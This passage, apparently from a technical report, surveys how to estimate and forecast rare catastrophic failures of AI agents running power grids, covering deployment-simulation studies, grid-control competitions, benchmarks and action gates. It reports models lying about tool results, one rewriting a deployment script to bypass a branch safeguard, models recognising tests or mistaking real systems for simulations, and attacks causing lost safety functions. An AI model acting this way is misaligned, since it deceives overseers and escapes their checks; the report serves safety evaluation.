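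These experiments cover only single tokens, while an agent's mistake may develop over hundreds of steps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how often a model fails across all the responses it could give to one prompt. It draws responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reweights them to estimate the original's failure rate. If the altered version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce, the estimate can become erratic or collapse, even when the altered version produces plenty of other failures.

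### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests. For each query, they measure the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. This is useful even when no harmful response appears, because a query with a one-in-1,000 chance of producing one is more worrying than a query with a one-in-a-billion chance. They then plot how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

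The method converts each probability p into the score −log(−log p), because the points fall on a straight line only after this transformation. It then fits a line through the ten highest scores in the test and uses that line to estimate the expected score for a larger number of queries. It relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

Suppose a utility tests 1,000 situations. The ten riskiest each have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a dangerous command, and the single riskiest has a 10⁻³ chance. Moving from the riskiest 1 in 100 situations to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If each further tenfold step also shrinks it by a quarter, the riskiest of 10,000 situations would have a 10⁻²·²⁵ chance and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷, or one in 50. A thousand feeders would make 100,000 decisions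 in two days.

Jones and colleagues tested this by asking Anthropic's Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries per case. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the data.

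They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions under different instructions. Those forecasts were more accurate, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions rather than operating anything.

The method has been tested only up to a thousandfold increase, and only on queries from the same source as the test. The feeder target of one catastrophe in 18.25 million decisions would therefore require about 18,000 test situations, with a reliable probability for each. Jones and colleagues could often read that probability directly from the model. If a utility's agent can cause the same accident through many different commands, the utility would have to run each situation repeatedly, and 100 runs are too few to measure a chance of one in 10,000.

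### Precise estimates that are wrong

The standard error covers only the error from random sampling, and the disturbance model can introduce a much larger one. Suppose real disturbances in the earlier example vary by 10 per cent more than the tester assumed. The failure threshold is then 4.3 standard deviations away instead of 4.75, and failures are almost eight times more common. The 540 runs would still produce an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of 10 per cent.

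A sampler can also miss a whole region of failures. Suppose the agent that fails above 4.75 also fails below −4, because it mishandles very low voltage. The second kind of failure has a probability of about 32 in a million, which brings the true total to about 33 in a million. A sampler centred on 4.75 would draw a value below −4 about once in a billion billion runs, so its estimate would be one in a million, with a small standard error. More runs would shrink the standard error further without correcting the estimate.

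One defence is to draw some runs from the original distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does this to limit the weights. If a tenth of the runs come from that distribution, no failure can have a weight above ten. But that is only 54 of the 540 runs, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is less than one in 500. A better defence would be to search for different kinds of failure first, for example with adaptive stress testing, and then centre part of the sampling on each one.

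Neither step helps with hazards that the simulator cannot produce. If the simulator does not model substation fires, the estimate leaves them out, however many runs the tester makes. A related problem is an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, and then estimating whether the model would ever act catastrophically. They do not test this idea in their experiments.

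A utility can check its sampling method on an easier problem. It could weaken the agent until it fails about once in 10,000 simulated days, measure that rate with a million plain runs, and see whether importance sampling gives the same rate. At ten seconds per decision, this would take about six days on 1,000 computers. A mismatch would show that the sampling method is faulty, but a match would be weaker evidence that it works for the full-strength agent, which may fail in ways that the weakened one does not.

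## How closely simulated forecasts have matched real use

A utility can estimate a system's failure rate in simulation, but only real use can show whether the estimate was right. The difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in real use is called the fidelity gap. For language models, some of the best measurements of this gap come from chatbots, because developers can forecast a new model's behaviour by replaying old conversations with it, then check the forecast within weeks of its release.

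### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), forecast how often new models would misbehave and then measured how often they did. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
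3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and record how often each behaviour occurs as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

OpenAI's established safety tests use prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models. These tests show how a new model handles hard cases, but not how often those cases come up. A random sample of real requests contains hard and easy ones in their usual proportions.

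The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used each model's conversations to forecast the next model's behaviour, which gave three forecasts. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and lying about tool results. Another language model graded the replies. If the grader misses the same misbehaviour in the replayed conversations and in real use, the forecast will still look accurate.

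The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after those models' releases. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly before release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts six weeks later. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. It can be compared with the older tests on nine kinds of forbidden content, whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the older tests in seven. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had ever produced any in those tests, so they forecast no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the older tests nine times.

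The predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some behaviours are over a hundred times more common than others, and a forecast can get a high correlation just by separating the common ones from the rare ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

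| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay came closer than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse because a few of its errors were large. It came closer in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A utility about to replace its solar agent's model needs to know about large changes, so the replay could still be useful.

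The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this behaviour would become rarer, but it became about three times more common and occurred 21 times as often as forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

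For infrastructure, the direction of forecast errors matters as well as their size. The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. If a utility relied on forecasts with similar errors, its agent would be more dangerous than expected in the cases where the forecasts were least accurate.

The search for unlisted misbehaviour succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found it when they later ran the search on a replay for that model. Running the search before release would therefore have revealed the behaviour to OpenAI. But this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence about whether the search would find a rare one.

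### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on a replay of its real conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any difference from the real rates, apart from chance, had to come from the environment. The difference between this replay and the original forecast showed the effect of the change in conversations.

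The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software than the one that serves customers. They have since corrected this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because the result of a web search or a file command depends on the state of the world when it runs.

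Changes in the conversations had a smaller but not negligible effect. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. A utility would do better to replay at least a full year of records, because last month's are a poor guide to how a power network will run in the coming winter.

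### Simulating the tools

Agents make the environment much harder to reproduce. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each call can change files that later calls read. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems would solve this, but could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had originally done with GPT-5.4. The simulator could see what the tools had returned in the original task, run commands on a copy of the code from the date of the task, look up past tool responses, and read network services without changing them. A third model then tried to pick the real version of each task over the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked this extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time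 when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

This test measures whether the simulation looks real, but a simulation of a power network also has to get the physics right. Suppose the solar agent raises an export limit and the simulator reports 243 volts when the true figure would be 257. Both numbers look normal in a log, so a judge reading the log would not notice the error, and the simulated agent would continue as if the voltage were safe. A utility therefore needs an engineering model of the feeder and must check it against measurements.

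OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 of them, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a safeguard allowed only code from the main branch to go live, and the model rewrote the deployment script to make an exception for the code it had been asked to release. The grid agent that Marklund and colleagues imagine does something similar when it loosens the protective trips.

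### Testing with public conversations

A regulator or outside researcher usually cannot see a developer's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 64 per cent of comparisons, the forecasts based on public data were right about which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

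In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. An outside auditor of a grid agent would need records from grids, which utilities may be reluctant to publish for security reasons.

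### Models that recognise a test

A forecast also fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as real use or tests. In each group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the records as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But it labelled only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. Replayed conversations contain few clues because real users wrote the requests for real purposes.

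The researchers also looked for signs of awareness in the models' written reasoning. They measured, for example, how often a model reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Models did this in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, 0.08 per cent of replayed ones and 62 per cent of tests designed to reveal scheming.

Making simulations realistic has worked less well with newer models. In the replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. Because the original records came from several models, comparing them with the replay doesn't show how much of the increase came from the simulation and how much from the model. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol showed awareness of a test,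 GPT-6 Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of runs in Apollo's own scenarios, and in 51 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights of OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that the earlier model was often aware without saying so. If that is right, counts based on written reasoning are too low.

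The opposite mistake, treating a real system as a simulation, may be more dangerous in a control room because the model may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also tested GPT-6 Astra, notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went beyond their permitted task. An agent trained for months on a simulated feeder could make the same mistake, so a utility should test how it behaves when real measurements look odd.

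A utility can apply the same labelling test by giving the agent's underlying model a mixture of plant and simulator records and asking which are real. If the model can tell them apart, the utility can find out which details reveal the simulator, such as measurements without noise or clocks that never drift. Correcting these details also makes the simulation more accurate.

### The gap on physical equipment

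Friction, wear and delay can make a physical machine behave very differently from its model, and chatbot replays leave them out. OpenAI's robotics team measured the effect in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The team trained a controller entirely in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand through a series of requested positions. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50 positions.

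In simulation, the median trial reached the maximum score of 50. On the real hand, the median was 13, and scores across ten trials ranged from 1 to 50. The simulated score did not indicate this, because the controller had already reached the top of the scale.

During training, the team randomly varied the simulator's physics, including friction and the weight of the block, so that the controller could not rely on any one set of values. The gap would have been larger without this variation. A controller trained without it had a median of zero on the real hand.

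A feeder is easier to model than fingers touching a block, since engineers have well-tested equations for voltage and current, but they can still have the wrong data for a line or a switch. A utility could vary these details in its simulator too, and see whether the agent's catastrophe rate rises sharply when a line's properties differ slightly from those on file.

### What a utility could forecast

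To replay past decisions, a utility needs records of similar ones. Most utilities have years of measurements and switching logs, but these would not include decisions by a new agent. They record situations that staff or an older program created, and the agent might put the feeder into different ones. Williams and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that the method works when what a model can do changes suddenly. Moving an agent from giving advice to closed-loop control is such a change.

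The OpenAI replays also covered only one reply at a time. Early experiments with several replies did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but that finding is unlikely to hold for a control loop. After the agent's first decision, the log no longer shows what would have happened next, so the utility has to calculate it with a model of the grid.

Even with good records, the method cannot measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. The feeder target of one catastrophe in 18.25 million decisions is about 90 times rarer. If the agent only just met the target, a replay of a million decisions would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such events but have not yet tested it in their replays.

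A utility could also replay more decisions. Under the 3/n rule, it would need to replay 55 million without a catastrophe, but it should also allow for the gap between simulation and real use. If its forecasts might be too low by a factor of 21, as the forecast for calculator hacking was, it would need 1.15 billion decisions, which is 63 years of records from 1,000 feeders.

Independent relays make the task much easier because the agent then has to meet only the looser limit of one dangerous situation in 182,500 decisions. With the same allowance, this requires replaying about 11.5 million decisions. A thousand feeders produce that many in less than eight months, but data from that period alone would miss at least one season.

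## Experiments with AI operators in simulated grids and plants

Researchers have let AI systems run whole power grids in simulation. The longest series of these experiments came from RTE, the company that operates France's high-voltage grid. In 2019 it launched a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, which ran in several rounds until 2023.

### The French grid competitions

RTE wanted to encourage reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. From 2020, the contestants' agents operated grids in Grid2Op, RTE's free simulator, which runs in five-minute steps. At each step, an agent reads the flow on every line and the power produced and consumed at every substation. It can do nothing, switch a line on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation or, in later rounds, change how much power stations produce. Grid2Op then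 calculates the new flows.

A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, which can start a cascade. The run ends in a blackout as soon as any substation can no longer supply its customers. The competitions therefore measured physical failure, but they counted losing one substation the same as losing the whole grid. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), the simulator also handled voltage and the balance between supply and demand, so the tests left out two common ways for a real grid to fail.

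| Round | Substations | What was new | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Running a grid by switching alone | Neural networks (two winners) |
| 2020, first | 36 | Lines out of service for maintenance | Neural network, with a fixed rule for reconnecting lines |
| 2020, second | 36 and 118 | Attacks on lines; changing shares of renewable power | Neural network that checks its best ideas in the simulator |
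| 2021 | 36 | Agents can call for human help | Fixed rules combined with a neural network |
| 2022 | 118 | 40 per cent renewable power, under 3 per cent fossil | Search through possible sequences of actions |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of 2022 | Neural network trained in stages, plus an optimiser |

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the second round of 2020, which had two tracks of 24 simulated weeks each. On the robustness track, an opponent program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, the share of renewable power varied. For each week, an agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than leaving the grid alone, 80 for avoiding a blackout all week, and up to 100 if it also cut costs.

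Baidu, a Chinese technology company with no background in power systems, won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. Every leading agent failed to finish the same nine of the 24 robustness weeks and the same seven of the 24 adaptability weeks. Marot and colleagues judged that seven of those nine robustness weeks still looked solvable when the agents failed.

The winner thus caused or failed to prevent a blackout in at least nine of the 24 weeks on the robustness track. This is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary operation, because the organisers picked the weeks to cover a range of difficult problems and the opponent kept attacking. The figure is also imprecise because there were so few weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 59 per cent.

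Computing time did not prevent a better estimate. The rules gave agents 30 minutes to run. Even if every simulated week took that long, 1,000 computers could simulate 3,000 years, the length of clean record needed for the solar feeder, in just over three days.

### How the best agents failed

On the robustness track, almost all the weeks that the agents failed to finish were in winter, when demand is higher. On the adaptability track, the agents failed only when renewables supplied 27 or 32 per cent of the power, and 32 per cent was slightly outside the range they had trained on. A grid operator could have foreseen both patterns and put staff in charge at those times.

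In one December week, the opponent cut a very high-voltage line at six in the morning, and only Baidu's agent survived. It took 20 actions in four hours, some in combinations of three to five that human operators would find hard even to analyse. It then failed after another attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, a person could probably have handled. They concluded that such an agent is better as an assistant than as an autonomous operator. But they also list this week as one of two that were nearly impossible without extra tools such as cutting off some customers, so their evidence from it is mixed.

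Agents performed poorly when they faced disturbances they had not encountered in training. An agent from the first round of 2020, which had no opponent, scored 58 under that round's rules but 19 once the opponent was added. Baidu's later agent, which had trained against the opponent, scored 71 without it and 61 with it. A utility that leaves a type of fault out of its training simulator should expect a similar drop in performance when that fault occurs.

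Simple programs did surprisingly well. The runner-up on the adaptability track used no machine learning. It tried 200 switching actions in the simulator in a fixed order and finished less than two points behind Baidu. In 2022, the second- and third-placed entries did not use learned agents. All the learned agents in the top ten of 2020 also tested actions in the simulator before taking them, so they depended on an accurate model of the grid.

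The 2021 round tested whether agents could detect when they were likely to fail. An agent could raise an alarm, and if a blackout followed, it gained points for warning in time and for naming the right part of the grid. Alarms were limited, so an agent could not raise one at every step. Such warnings are closer to what a control room needs than a confidence rating given after the task.

### Recent results on the competition grids

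On the smallest grid, agents now come close to a perfect score. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) presents an agent that looks ahead through possible sequences of actions, using a method based on the game-playing program AlphaZero. In about 100 runs of 28 simulated days each, it kept the 14-substation grid running for 98.4 per cent of the available time on average, compared with 10.5 per cent when the grid was left alone. The paper describes this as effectively solving the benchmark.

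Average survival time says little about how often blackouts happen, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The agent lost an average of 127 of the 8,064 steps in a run, with a standard deviation of 515. If most runs lost nothing, the few that failed must account for all the variation, and the share that failed must be at least

mean² / (mean² + standard deviation²) = 127² / (127² + 515²) ≈ 0.06

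At least one run in about 17 ended in a blackout, or at least one blackout per 16 months of simulated operation. The true rate may be higher, because Zetto and colleagues report each agent's best performance during training.

The 118-substation grid from 2022 remains much harder. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) tested several agents on it. One learned agent scored 42 on average and typically lasted a little over four days of a seven-day run. A greedy program, which needs no training, scored 38. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers designed with grid operators, still uses RTE's simulator. The researchers consider more realistic simulators necessary before deployment.

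### Language-model agents and the size of the grid

The competition agents were specialised programs that could only run a grid. Most experiments with language-model agents have tested them on engineering studies of a grid rather than on operating one.

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026), Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US connected language models to software that calculates power flows. They set six tasks of increasing difficulty on simulated grids of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes (points where lines and equipment connect). The easiest task was to find every node that could take a large new customer without breaking voltage or line limits. The hardest was to test every pair of equipment failures near a new customer and suggest remedies. They planned for two models to attempt each task ten times on each grid, for a total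 of 480 runs.

Only 70 of those runs could count as successes. On the two smaller grids, an OpenAI model solved the two easiest tasks in all 40 attempts, and a DeepSeek model solved them in 30 of 40. Neither model solved any of the four harder tasks, and runs on the two larger grids produced no results.

The failures on large grids came from the software around the models. It copied the whole network each time it tested a node, so a grid with ten times as many nodes took about 100 times as much work. It also sent the model a list of every piece of equipment, which on large grids was longer than the model could read at once. The harder tasks failed for a different reason: when asked to test single equipment failures, the OpenAI model kept trying to define what counted as a failure and never sent one to the solver.

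DeepSeek's ten failures on the easy tasks show how a small software fault can stop a model from correcting its own error. The model left out part of the new customer's load, then reran the calculation to correct this, but the software treated the new request as a repeat and returned the old, wrong answer. Both models also added recommendations that did not match the solver's numbers, even when the calculation was right, so an operator who read only the summary could have acted on bad advice.

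Four months later, the laboratory had fixed enough of the software to use a 10,000-node grid. In *AgentiGrid*, Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026) gave four models three closely specified tasks. One was to add a large load, simulate a short circuit at the same node and check whether the grid recovered. The agents issued the right commands in all 120 sessions, and their results matched those of a person using the same software.

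By the 3/n rule, 120 successes suggest a failure rate below one in 40, but only for these three tasks. The reports also contained mistakes that this score did not reflect. In two sessions, one model reported the lowest voltage anywhere on the grid as the voltage at the node under study, so the voltage drop there appeared to be about a sixth of its true size. An automatic check did not catch this because every number in the report was correct on its own.

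### PowerAgentBench

PowerAgentBench is a pair of public benchmarks that also test agents on engineering studies. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), an agent must find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a 39-node grid. The agent may test 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs and must then report the 20 it considers worst. If it misses a dangerous pair, an operator may wrongly treat the grid as secure.

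| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found | Worst pair found, as a share of the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Most heavily loaded lines first | 52% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |

Each model ran once on each of eight versions of the grid. GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, did much worse than a rule that an engineer could write in a few lines, and its results varied widely between versions. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer, although they had a tool for it. Newer models might do better. The benchmark measures task success on a simplified grid that leaves out voltage, and eight runs per model are too few to estimate a failure rate.

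*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents deal with events that unfold over seconds. In one task, the agent repairs a faulty computer model of a solar plant by changing four settings, with at most five tries. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs and Haiku 4.5 in nine. The test software refused any other change, so the results do not show whether the agents would have kept to the limits by themselves.

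In the other task, the agent ranks ten short circuits by danger, simulates the worst three and evaluates equipment that might prevent a collapse. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small Qwen model failed every time. Most failures came from trouble operating the simulator, not from misjudging the danger.

The equipment test shows why an agent should simulate a remedy before recommending it. One voltage-supporting machine at node 26 prevented the collapse and cut the severity score from 1 to 0.08. Adding a second machine at node 4 raised the score to 0.93. Every model that completed the task found this increase, but an agent that assumed more equipment is always safer would have recommended the dangerous two-machine design.

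Ten runs per model are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding in all ten.

### Agents that act on the simulated plant

A few language-model agents change the simulated equipment. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which can switch lines, adjust generators and cut off customers to clear a fault. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is too high at two nodes, and lowers the generators' settings. This example demonstrates closed-loop control in a simulator, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the agent fails.

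*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated nuclear control room run by five language-model agents. Outside messages led the team to lose a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 per cent of 149 attack sessions, depending on the model. These rates measure physical failure under attack, not in ordinary operation.

### A ladder of realism

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that run communication networks and computer services. They sort tests into five levels and argue that a test's level limits what a good result can prove.

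| Level | What the agent does | Example on the solar feeder |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions | Answers questions about logs or procedures | Explains a voltage alarm |
| Replay of tool use | Chooses tools and queries, and testers score each step | Looks up the right meter and maintenance note |
| Sandbox | Acts on a simulator or digital twin | Sets export limits in a model of the feeder |
| Live testbed | Works on a running system built for testing | Sets limits for real solar equipment in a laboratory |
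| Canary and rollback | Makes a small real change, watches the effect and reverses it if necessary | Changes one plant's limit and restores it if the voltage rises |

The RTE competitions, the Oak Ridge studies, both parts of PowerAgentBench, GridDebugAgent and the nuclear control room experiment are all sandbox tests. *PowerBench* (2026) belongs at a lower level than these, since its agents find and interpret artificial data from grid equipment. The agents did reasonably well with one device but struggled to compare several, often even after finding the evidence they needed.

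The ladder ranks tests by their setting, not by how much control the agent has. Oak Ridge and RTE both used sandboxes, but a mistake at Oak Ridge ended up in a report, while a bad switching action in RTE's Grid2Op affected every later step of the simulated week. In this respect, the older competitions are more relevant to a utility considering closed-loop control, even though their agents were not language models.

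Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much thinner evidence for agents that change a system. Communication networks and computer services do have tests on running systems. One they describe, AIOpsLab, sets up a working cloud service, introduces faults and scores whether the agent detects, diagnoses and repairs them. Another, ITBench, has 94 scenarios based on real computer operations, and in early results agents completed only 13.8 per cent of the tasks that involved keeping services running.

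For rare failures, they recommend that testers publish the number of failures, the amount of operation in which these occurred and a cautious confidence interval, and never report zero failures as zero risk. For an agent that runs a grid, the amount of operation would be measured in simulated weeks. Testers should count the weeks separately for winter and for high shares of renewable power, the conditions in which the competition agents failed most often.

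## Checking each action before it reaches the plant

None of these experiments shows an AI agent meeting a target as strict as the solar utility's. Engineers can work around this by putting a simpler mechanism between the unproven agent and the equipment. This mechanism, called an action gate, passes or blocks each action the agent proposes. Unlike a protection relay, the gate acts before anything in the plant changes.

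The gate does not have to be perfect. Suppose the solar agent proposes a dangerous export limit once in 1,000 decisions. If the gate lets through about one in 180 of those proposals, a dangerous limit reaches the plant roughly once in 180,000 decisions. That is about the rate the utility needs when independent relays back up the agent.

### Handing control to a simpler program

The simplex architecture is a long-established design of this kind. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system gets the safety of one and the features of the other. An advanced, unverified controller normally runs the plant, and a simple, verified controller is ready to replace it. A decision module checks the plant's state at short intervals and switches to the backup before the plant reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

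The decision module only has to check that the backup could still keep the plant safe after the advanced controller's command is carried out. It does not have to judge whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible.

The switch therefore has to happen some distance before the limit. Engineers often give voltage as a multiple of its nominal value, so 1.05 means 5 per cent too high. Suppose the feeder's limit is 1.05 and the backup sets every export limit to a fixed low value. If the solar plants take two minutes to respond, and the voltage can rise by up to 0.004 a minute in the meantime, the backup must take over at

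1.05 − 2 × 0.004 = 1.042

The calculation fails if one command from the agent can raise the voltage faster than that, which is another reason to cap the size of each change. It also fails if a fault alters how the feeder responds, because the backup may then be unable to recover from states that used to be safe.

Simplex suits the feeder because the feeder has a simple backup, but restoring a city's power after a blackout has no equally simple one. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance and relies on checks while the system runs. This way, engineers could use a more capable backup, but the plant's safety would depend more on those checks.

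### Shields for learned controllers

A controller that learns by trial and error can do damage while learning. Alshiekh and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), put a program called a shield between the controller and its environment to stop actions that would break a safety rule. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the breaker stays open until the crew has left the line". Software then builds the shield from the rules and a simplified model of the environment.

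The shield does not depend on the learner's internal workings, so a utility can keep the same shield when it replaces its agent's model. In the experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback is that someone must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. On the feeder, such a model is fairly easy to supply for voltage but much harder for an instruction in a maintenance note.

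### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea from simple rules to quantitative guarantees about advanced AI. Their scheme has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. For the feeder, it would contain the electrical equations and the possible range of sunshine, demand and faults.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of a listed catastrophe stays below one in 1,000 a year.
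- **A verifier** provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

A proof covers every situation in the model, not only those that testers try, but finding one is difficult. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. An alternative is to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, so the system must settle down. A small trusted program can check the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

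A proof of this kind applies only to the world model. If the model contains the wrong cable, the proof doesn't apply to the real feeder. As Ammann notes, people then mainly have to trust the specification and the assumptions behind it, which they have to audit.

### What ARIA has built

The programme Ammann directs belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has put £59 million into it. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and real-world applications.

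By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the machine-learning part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained that general-purpose models were likely to acquire the necessary skills soon without special funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

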